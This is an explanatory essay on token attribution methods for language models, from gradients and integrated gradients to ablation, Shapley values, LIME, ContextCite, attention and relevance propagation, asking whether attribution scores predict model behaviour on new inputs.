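# Whether token-level attribution scores predict language model behaviour on new inputs

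## What an attribution score says and what it would have to predict

Token attribution is a set of techniques for explaining a language model's output. Each technique assigns every piece of the input text a number, the attribution score, which estimates how much that piece contributed to the output. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the text, with darker shading for higher scores. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, list some common uses: finding out why a model produced a particular word, checking whether it relies on demographic details, and deciding which part of an input to change to alter the model's behaviour. The last use involves a prediction, because someone who edits a prompt based on a word's high score expects the model to respond to the edit. It is far from obvious that the score justifies this expectation.

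### Tokens, probabilities and targets

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, sets of characters, or combinations of words and punctuation, according to Microsoft's *Understanding tokens*. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the model's vocabulary is the full set of distinct tokens. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) shows that the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits "Hello world!" into three tokens: "Hello" (number 9906), " world" with its leading space (1917), and "!" (0).

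The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and computes from the embeddings one raw value for every token in the vocabulary. These raw values are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

P(w) = exp(logit of w) / sum of exp(logit of v) over all tokens v

A language model estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Researchers usually add the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3.

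An attribution method needs a single output quantity to explain, called the target. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the whole answer. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers a choice between the logit of one token, the full next-token distribution and the model's uncertainty. The target can also be the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens, in which case the scores explain why the model favours one over the other. Ferrando and colleagues justify this comparison on the grounds that many tokens with similar meanings compete for the same probability, so a score for one token alone mixes grammar with meaning.

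For a model M, an input x = [x₁, …, xₙ] and an output ŷ, *DePass* (2025) defines token attribution as assigning each token xᵢ a real number sᵢ that indicates its influence on ŷ. This definition involves only one input, but many methods measure each contribution against a baseline input, a reference text that is empty, masked or filled with substitute words. Some methods change the input and rerun the model, while others use gradients, the slopes of the target with respect to the embeddings.

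### A short prompt with its scores

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, demonstrate Captum, an open-source library from Meta, on the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". They asked how five parts of the prompt affected three hobbies in the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking", and obtained these scores:

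| Part of the prompt | Golf | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

Miglani and colleagues chose words and phrases as the units here because single tokens can be meaningless. For example, changing only "Palm" would produce a city that does not exist. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a tutorial that uses the same prompt, adds that a tokenizer can break "Palm" into "_Pal" and "m".

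A positive score means that the part made the hobby more likely. Since the target is a log-probability, the score of 1.08 for "Palm Coast" means that the city nearly tripled the probability of golf, averaged over different combinations of the other parts. The same city made hiking less likely, so its importance depends on the target. The hiking column covers only hiking as the next item after the model has already written "playing golf".

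The scores also depend on the alternative used for comparison. In the Captum tutorial, "Palm Coast" favours golf and disfavours hiking compared with Seattle, but a comparison with another golfing town might well give different scores. When the tutorial switches to a gradient-based method and to single tokens, the highest-scoring token is "lives". The score for the city could help someone guess Dave's hobbies at a new address, but it is hard to see how the score for "lives" could.

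### Three readings of "this word matters"

People tend to say of a high-scoring token that it matters, and the phrase can carry three claims which need different evidence.

An attribution score can mean that the output is sensitive to the token. Ferrando and colleagues describe the gradient as measuring how quickly the target changes when the token's embedding shifts by a tiny amount. But editing a text changes embeddings by more than a tiny amount. Replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" swaps one set of embeddings for another, and the gradient at the starting point may not hold along the way. The Bau Lab notes describe a common failure called saturation, in which the gradient is close to zero for an important input because the function has flattened out at that point.

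An attribution score can also mean that the output would change if the token were removed. Researchers check this by ablation, which means deleting or masking the token, running the model again and subtracting the new value of the target from the old one. The result is easier to interpret because it comes from actually running the model without the token, but each run tests only one deletion. The Captum tutorial gives the example of a model that predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. If only the job or only the city is removed, the other keeps golf likely. Both therefore score about zero, even though removing them together may make golf much less likely. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called an interaction, and a list with one number per token cannot represent it.

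The strongest reading of an attribution score is that the model will treat the word the same way in other inputs. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) shows how this reading can fail for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In a sentence containing "not bad", the word "not" received a positive score, which was accurate for that sentence. A reader who expected "not" to have the same effect in a sentence containing "not good" would have been wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues call the range of inputs to which an explanation applies its coverage. Their alternative is an explicit rule that the model answers "positive" for at least 95% of similar sentences containing both "not" and "bad". The rule makes no prediction for sentences missing either word. An attribution score has no stated coverage, so the reader has to guess which other inputs it applies to.

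In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) present a Google tool that displays attribution scores over long prompts. They state that most methods of this kind do not causally predict model behaviour, but defend them as "useful heuristics" that direct a developer to what is likely to be important.

Their case studies fit that modest description. In one, a prompt for recommending restaurant dishes leads the model to tell a customer who cannot eat eggs that a quiche is worth trying. The heatmap highlights a worked example in the prompt, which the developer sees is mistaken because it recommends onion soup to someone who dislikes onions. The scores narrow the search, but the developer has to correct the example and rerun the model to test whether it caused the problem. In another case, the developer removes some annotations from an arithmetic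 prompt. The scores then concentrate on the relevant numbers, as hoped, but the model still gets the sum wrong. These cases are illustrations, not measurements, but the arithmetic one shows that a heatmap can look more sensible while the model still fails. Tenney and colleagues leave it to future work to establish when the scores accurately predict changes in behaviour.

### Four kinds of new input

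How much a forecast demands of the scores depends on how far the new input lies from the one that produced them. Roughly in order of distance, the new input can be:

- the same prompt with parts removed, such as Dave's prompt without the city;
- the same prompt with a realistic edit, such as "Seattle, WA" in place of "Palm Coast, FL";
- a different input of the same kind, such as another person's profile, another film review from the same collection, or another question about the same passage;
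- an input under distribution shift, which is a systematic difference between the inputs on which people trained or studied the model and those it meets later. Scores from short English profiles might then have to support forecasts about legal letters, or about profiles in another language.

The ordering is not strict. Miglani and colleagues warn that deleting tokens can produce text unlike anything in normal use, where the model's output may be unreliable. With tokens deleted, Dave's prompt shares more words with the original than the Seattle version does, but it is stranger text. If a researcher computed a score by deleting one token, the score already records the effect of that deletion. A deletion tests prediction only if nobody has run it yet, as might be the case for deleting several tokens together.

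When a new input differs more from the original, predicting the model's answer can require information that an explanation of the original answer doesn't contain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in which a model compares weights and answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. Even a perfect explanation of that answer would not be enough to predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the forecaster also needs the model's estimate of the bill's weight. The paper studies explanations that models write about themselves, but attribution scores have the same problem. To limit it, Mayne and colleagues use real data and choose new inputs that differ from the original in at most two recorded features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. They allow two changes because varying a single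 feature would not test whether an explanation captures interactions between features.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong. Plausibility makes that situation worse because it gives the judge less reason to doubt. Attribution scores are faithful if the output depends on the tokens in the way the scores indicate.

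Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather know for which models, tasks and regions of input an explanation is faithful enough to use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts both the distinction and the graded view.

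Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They test this in two ways. In forward simulation, people study some examples and then predict the model's outputs on different ones. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of that input, called the counterfactual input. An explanation's simulatability is how much it improves these predictions. The person or model making the predictions is the predictor.

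Recent studies often use a language model as the predictor. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, have it guess the answer to a new question twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and report the difference in accuracy. Mayne and colleagues then divide by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

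If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, the gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 30, or 0.2. A negative value means the explanation made the predictor less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues use the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This seems right as a requirement, but an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system whose heatmap highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, though the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

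The subtraction is necessary because people and models can often predict much of a model's output without an explanation. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, students who had not yet seen any explanations predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on personal records used to predict income. Hase and Bansal had balanced the set between the model's correct and incorrect outputs so that knowing the right answer would not be enough.

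In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balanced their data in the same way, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Language models given only a task description and the category names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a predictor must anticipate at least 40% of the other model's mistakes. Language models tend to misclassify the same texts, which probably helps. So when a predictor that also sees attribution scores is right 70% of the time, the scores may have contributed nothing.

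It also matters which input the scores belong to. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples in their forward test separate from the test examples, so that an explanation could not reveal the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise compares a predictor trained with explanations against one trained without them, but the first predictor also receives explanations for the unseen test inputs. That design can measure how informative an explanation is about its own input, but it cannot show that scores from old inputs predict behaviour on a new one, because computing scores for the new input requires running the model on it, which already produces the output.

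## How the scores are computed

Attribution methods can use gradients, ablations, or values that the model already computes while processing the text. Depending on the method, computing the scores takes anywhere from less than one extra run of the model to thousands of runs. The methods also measure different things, so two correct calculations can give the same word scores with opposite signs.

### Gradients

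The gradient of the target with respect to a token is a list of slopes, one for each number in the token's embedding. Ferrando and colleagues describe two common ways of turning this list into a single score:

gradient norm: score of token i = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

gradient × input: score of token i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the target and xᵢ is the embedding of token i. The norm is the length of the vector of slopes, so it is never negative and cannot show whether the token raised or lowered the target. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products, so its score can be negative.

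*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explains the second formula by analogy with linear models, where people multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to find the feature's contribution. In a linear model, that product is exactly how much the output would fall if the feature were zero. A language model is not linear, so the product can differ from the actual change in output.

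Both scores need one forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the model, and one backward pass, which works from the output back to the embeddings and computes all the slopes at once. Liu and colleagues timed an example on one graphics card, where the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027. The backward pass was quick because they computed slopes only for the embeddings and not for the model's parameters. Computing slopes requires access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell their models through an online interface usually don't give.

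### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation, the flattening that hides an important input from the gradient, with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both gradient scores are zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Something similar can happen when a prompt contains so much evidence for an answer that slightly weakening any one piece would make no difference.

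The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, integrated gradients, collects slopes along the whole way from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the entire change in the output.

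With several inputs, the exact scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A computer can only approximate the scores by sampling the slopes at a limited number of points, so users can check the approximation by comparing its sum with f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

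The scores depend on the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They acknowledge that this input does not correspond to any text. The points along the line, such as the one halfway between zero and the embedding of "Seattle", don't correspond to words either. Bau Lab's notes list other baselines, including padding tokens and an average embedding, and describe a variant that follows a curved path closer to real words. In every version, the score divides up the change in the model's output between an artificial starting point and the prompt, so it does not measure the effect of replacing one word with another.

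Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients by mathematical requirements because they could think of no experiment that would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the effects of unnatural test inputs. They proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that several such proofs favour integrated gradients, but points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs therefore give little reassurance that the scores predict anything.

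### Removing one token at a time

Leave-one-out ablation removes each token in turn:

score of token i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

A prompt of 1,000 tokens requires 1,001 runs, one with the original prompt and one with each token deleted, which is why many researchers score sentences instead.

There are several ways to test a model without a given token. The simplest is to delete the token and close the gap. Another is to leave the token in place but block the model from attending to it. ReAGent, described in the Bau Lab notes, replaces the token with plausible alternatives from a second language model, which keeps the text more natural. Each method measures the effect of a different change, so the same token can get different scores.

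Scoring is harder for models that return only text, because their answers to the same prompt can vary from run to run. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) deals with this by sampling many answers. The method swaps a token for one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, collects answers to the original and altered prompts, and measures how similar they are in meaning. It compares this with the similarity among answers to the original prompt alone, so that ordinary randomness does not count as an effect. In one illustration, a model giving legal advice is sensitive to the person's name, which should be irrelevant. The score shows that the advice changes with the name but not whether it gets better or worse, so the result is a reason to investigate further.

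### Ablation and Shapley values on "not good"

Suppose that a model rates how positive a text is and gives these values:

| Text | f |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| good | 2 |
| not good | −2 |

Ablation starts from the full phrase. Removing "not" leaves "good", so the score of "not" is −2 − 2 = −4. Removing "good" leaves "not", so the score of "good" is −2 − (−1) = −1.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, start from the empty text and add the words in every possible order. If "not" comes first, it changes the rating by −1, and "good" then changes it by another −1. If "good" comes first, it adds 2, and "not" then changes the rating by −4. Averaging over the two orders gives:

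"not": (−1 − 4) / 2 = −2.5

"good": (−1 + 2) / 2 = +0.5

Ablation gives "good" a score of −1 and the Shapley method gives it +0.5, and both are correct. The −1 is the effect of "good" in the finished phrase. An editor who is about to delete the word needs this score, because the deletion will raise the rating by 1. The +0.5 is the average effect of "good" over texts with and without "not". It would mislead the editor, but it suits someone who wants to divide the total of −2 fairly between the words, since the Shapley values of −2.5 and +0.5 add up to −2, while the ablation scores add up to −5.

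The difference arises because the words interact. Their separate effects, −1 and +2, add up to +1, but the phrase's rating is −2, which is 3 lower. Ablation adds the whole −3 to each word's separate effect, and Shapley values add half of it to each. Neither pair of scores shows that "good" alone would be rated 2.

Gradient methods can disagree in the same way. Let a and b represent how much of "not" and "good" is present, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The simplest smooth function that matches the table is f = −a + 2b − 3ab. On this function, gradient × input at the full phrase gives −4 for "not" and −1 for "good", the same as ablation. Integrated gradients gives −2.5 and +0.5, the same as the Shapley values. A real model can behave differently between the table's four points, so these matches may not hold.

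For n parts of a prompt, the Shapley value of part i is:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other parts. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before i. A prompt with 20 parts has more than a million subsets, so software estimates the average from a sample. SHAP is the best-known family of such estimates.

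Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line between these points, where x₁ is always smaller, so it attributes the entire change of 1 to x₁. Shapley values attribute one half to each input. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", but also worry that Shapley values rely on mixtures of the input and the baseline that may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

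### Fitting an additive model to many ablations

LIME, another widely used method, makes many copies of the prompt with random parts missing, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results:

f ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is missing, and the fitted weights w are the attribution scores. The fit minimises the squared errors, usually counting errors more heavily for copies that more closely resemble the original.

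The weight given to each text can decide the sign of a score. For "not good", a fit that weights all four texts equally gives −2.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", the same as the Shapley values, and the formula is wrong by 0.75 on each text. If the empty text gets no weight, the formula fits the other three perfectly and the scores become −4 and −1, the same as ablation. LIME can therefore give either pair of scores, or values between them, depending on a setting that a reader of the heatmap probably never sees.

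ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applies this approach to long documents that a user supplies together with a question. It usually treats each sentence as one part and works as follows:

1. Drop a random set of sentences, each with a probability of one half.
2. Compute the probability p that the model would still give its original response.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better than a probability does.
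4. After repeating this many times, fit the formula with LASSO, a technique that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

For a response about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough to estimate scores for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights from 32 results, but LASSO can get close if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was often true in news summaries and answers to questions, where few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when removed. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

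ContextCite computes its weights from random copies of the document, which typically lack about half the text. A weight therefore describes what a sentence contributes alongside a random half of the others, whereas leave-one-out describes what it contributes when all the others are present. If a document states a fact twice, deleting one statement may change nothing, but ContextCite can still give both some credit because many of its copies contain only one of them.

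A high weight also does not mean that the sentence supports the response. When a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, that sentence should score highly because it caused the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call identifying such causes contributive attribution. They distinguish it from corroborative attribution, which finds sentences that support a claim, as ordinary citations do.

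### Long documents

Scoring every word in a long document takes a lot of computation, and most of the words will not matter. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which starts with large units and splits only the important ones. It might first score sentences, then break the few highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and score again. For a document of 50 sentences with 20 words each, splitting three sentences into words leaves 107 units to score instead of 1,000.

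MExGen can use any of three scoring procedures:

- plain leave-one-out;
- C-LIME, a version of LIME that removes only a few units at a time and typically needs five or ten ablations per unit, where standard LIME uses thousands in total;
- L-SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from combinations of nearby units only.

In all three methods, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units. Removing only a few units at a time keeps the altered texts close to the original, which should push C-LIME's scores towards those of leave-one-out. Saving runs can make MExGen miss words that affect the response. If one word in a sentence favours the response and another counts against it, the sentence as a whole may score near zero, and MExGen would then never examine the two words separately.

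### Attention weights

Most current language models contain many attention heads, components that move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For each position i, a head computes a weight for every position j up to and including i, and the weights add up to one:

aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

The model computes the query vector qᵢ and the key vector kⱼ from its current representations of positions i and j, and d is the dimension of these vectors. The head then adds up another set of vectors, the values, in proportion to the attention weights. The simplest attention-based score for a token is the weight it receives, averaged over all heads and layers. This score takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the weights.

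There are good reasons to doubt that these averages measure influence. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the weights ignore the size of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less to the result than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. Some tokens, called attention sinks, also receive large weights regardless of their meaning. After the first layer, each position holds a mixture of information from several tokens, so a weight on the position of "lawyer" is partly a weight on other tokens.

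Attention rollout and attention flow are methods for tracing how information from different tokens mixes across layers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, adjusting for the connections that carry each position's content past the attention heads. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token to the output. According to the Bau Lab notes, both agree better with ablation and gradients than raw attention weights do.

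Whether attention explains a model's output became a public dispute in 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that it does not. Bau Lab's notes describe their three tests. Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradient-based scores and often found little correlation. They then replaced the weights with different ones and often got the same prediction. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged, and found them for many tasks. If two contradictory heatmaps go with the same prediction, it is hard to justify believing the first.

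Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one example at a time, whereas a real model computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. No trained model might produce an alternative pattern that works for one example. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained entire models to make the same predictions with different attention, and found convincing alternatives harder to obtain than the earlier paper had suggested. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. But they agreed that attention explains little on tasks where a model does equally well with uniform weights.

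The reply weakens the claim that attention weights are arbitrary but does not show that they predict what happens when the input changes. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith came closer to testing this, also in 2019, by setting individual attention weights to zero. They found that the size of a weight gave some indication of the effect of removing it, but gradients predicted the effect better.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, take a practical way out of the dispute. They assume that some heads are informative and others are not, and learn from ablations which ones to rely on. Their method, AT2, computes:

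score of part s = Σ over all heads h of θₕ × (attention that head h pays to s)

AT2 averages the attention over the tokens of the response. To learn the coefficients θ, it blocks the model's attention to random parts of many training prompts, measures how the probability of the response changes, and adjusts θ to maximize the correlation between the summed scores and the measured changes.

One of the paper's examples shows why the heads need separate coefficients. A model reads a report of an American football game and answers that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 puts high weight on 27, 21 and 25, the distances of the player's three field goals, while two other heads attend to apparently unrelated parts of the report. A plain average weights all the heads equally, so it mixes the first head's attention with that of the other two.

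Training uses 2,000 prompts with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, Cohen-Wang and colleagues can score a new prompt in less than half the time of a single forward pass. An AT2 score estimates what an ablation would show on the new prompt from the results of ablations on other prompts. Experiments described later test how accurate these estimates are.

### Relevance propagation

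Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target's value at the output and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until each input token has a share. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the main principle as conservation, which means that the shares in every layer add up to the logit being explained.

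In a layer that adds up weighted inputs, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it put into the sum:

Rᵢ = Σ over outputs j of (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here xᵢwᵢⱼ is the amount that input i contributed to output j, and zⱼ is the total. Suppose two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to a total of 3, and the total has a relevance of 6. The first input then receives 8 and the second −2, which add up to 6. In practice the rule adds a small number to the denominator, since a total close to zero would make the shares extremely large.

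Attention is harder to handle because a head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended the rules to cover it. The rules must split the relevance that arrives at a head between the attention weights and the values, then pass the weights' share back through softmax, where every output depends on every input. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses rules of this kind. It redistributes relevance across all the softmax inputs but, as an approximation, passes it unchanged through normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs.

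*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains that the rules amount to gradient × input with a modified gradient, so the scores can be computed quickly, in a single backward pass.

The result is a set of shares under particular accounting rules, and different rules can give different shares for the same behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this for an earlier version of LRP with two small networks:

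f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every possible input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, LRP gives them different scores, while integrated gradients gives them the same scores. Scores that depend on how a network performs the calculation may be useful to a researcher studying its internals, and AttnLRP can also score a model's internal components. But the difference between the networks' LRP scores cannot help predict behaviour, because both networks always behave the same way.

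### Newer gradient methods

Two methods from 2026 start from the limits of ordinary gradients in language models. Jacobian Scopes, by Liu and colleagues, changes what the gradient measures. It takes the final internal vector y, from which the model computes all its logits, and scores token t as:

influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖, where Jₜ = ∂y/∂xₜ

Jₜ contains the slope of every number in y with respect to every number in the token's embedding, and v is the direction in which the researcher measures movement. The method has three versions, one for each target. In Semantic Scope, v is the direction that raises the logit of a chosen word, so the score is the usual gradient norm. Liu and colleagues used this version on a small Llama model and found that the prediction "liberal" depended on the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" on "the South".

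Fisher Scope covers the whole next-token distribution. Liu and colleagues set v to the direction in which a small movement of y changes that distribution most. An ordinary gradient of the KL divergence, the usual measure of change between two distributions, would be zero for every token, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed. Temperature Scope measures effects on the length of y. A longer y scales up all the logits in proportion, which makes the model more confident in its leading candidates. When Llama continued a chaotic series of numbers, Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent values.

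Each version takes one backward pass. The scores are never negative, so they can show that a token affects the model's confidence but not whether the token raises or lowers it.

HETA, from Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, tries to catch influence that the slope misses. When a slope is zero, the target can still bend away from its current value as the input moves further, and second derivatives measure this bending. HETA combines three quantities:

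score of token i = Mᵢ × (β × Sᵢ + γ × Iᵢ)

- Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention paths that lead to the predicted word, adjusted for the size of the vectors that travel along them.
- Sᵢ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability around the token's embedding.
- Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked.

Pramanik and colleagues set both β and γ to 0.5. Because M multiplies the other terms, a token with little attention leading to the output gets a low score even if masking it greatly changes the prediction. The curvature term uses only the second derivatives within a single token's embedding, so it measures how nonlinear one token's effect is, not how two tokens such as "not" and "good" interact, although they present it as a way to capture interactions. The sum also adds a curvature to a divergence, so a HETA score of 0.2 does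 not correspond to any particular change in the output.

HETA also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a masked run for each token in addition to the curvature estimates. To save time, the default version approximates the curvature within windows of 512 tokens. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, Pramanik and colleagues computed the second-order terms in only the last six layers. They list running time, memory use and long texts as the method's main weaknesses.

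### How the target changes the answer

Scores depend on the target, as the example of Dave's hobbies illustrates. MExGen also works with models that return only text, without probabilities, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed other targets. They use the similarity between each new response and the original one, measured for instance with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts.

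To see how much the choice of target matters, Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored the same news articles with six targets and compared the rankings of the text units. With C-LIME on a small summarisation model, two of the similarity measures had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means identical order. The average log-probability of the original summary correlated much less with the five text-based targets, at 0.43 to 0.58. Log-probability scores performed best when they evaluated the scores using the other targets, so they recommend log-probability wherever it is available. However, when they showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced the summary, and 35% chose log-probability. The practitioners were judging how the explanations looked, so their preference is evidence of plausibility rather than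 faithfulness.

The target can also be one part of a response. ContextCite can explain a single sentence by using that sentence's probability given the document, the question and everything the model wrote before it. It keeps the earlier sentences fixed while it removes parts of the document. A fact in the document that shaped the first sentence may therefore get little credit for the second, even if the second only repeats the first.

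Researchers call a target contrastive if it compares two candidate words. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continues with "barking". One can ask why it predicted "barking" at all, why "barking" instead of "crying", or why "barking" instead of "walking". The target for the last two is a difference:

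log P(A) − log P(B) = logit of A − logit of B

The equation holds because softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels. For ablation, Shapley values, gradient × input and integrated gradients, a token's contrastive score is its score for A minus its score for B, as long as both scores use logits as the target.

For example, suppose that "from" raises the logits of "barking", "crying" and "walking" by 4 each, since all three fit the grammar, and that "dog" raises "barking" by 3 and "walking" by 2.5 but does not change "crying". With "barking" alone as the target, "from" scores higher than "dog". Subtracting the score for either alternative reduces the score of "from" to zero. "Dog" scores 3 against "crying" but only 0.5 against "walking", because dogs both bark and walk. This subtraction does not work for gradient norms, which have no sign, so one has to take the gradient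 of the logit difference instead.

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to models that sort texts into categories. The method projects the model's internal representation of a text to keep only the features that separate two chosen categories. A word can then count in favour of a category when it is compared with one alternative, but be irrelevant when the same category is compared with another.

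The contrast between two outputs, A and B, is often the more useful target for predicting the effect of an edit. Whether a model switches from A to B depends on the gap between their logits, and a word that raises both equally doesn't change that gap. But the forecaster has to name B in advance, and the scores don't show whether the edit will make the model choose a third word instead.

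## How the scores are tested

Two attribution methods can disagree about a word even when neither contains a mistake. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient × input and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model was using names to classify reviews would not know what to conclude. Nobody can look up the correct scores, because a large network has no readable record of which words affected its output. Researchers therefore have to test the scores indirectly, and most do so by deleting words and measuring how the output changes.

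### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes tokens in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and records the probability of the original output after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty or masked text and puts the tokens back in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise quickly. Researchers plot the probability at each step and summarise each curve by the area under or above it. Whether a high number is good depends on which area they chose.

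Pramanik and colleagues also delete tokens from the lowest score upwards, which should leave the output intact for as long as possible, and measure the gap between the two deletion curves. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses a simpler version with one step in each direction. It zeroes the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens, which should cause a large drop in the probability of the correct next token. It then zeroes the embeddings of all the other tokens instead, which should cause a small drop.

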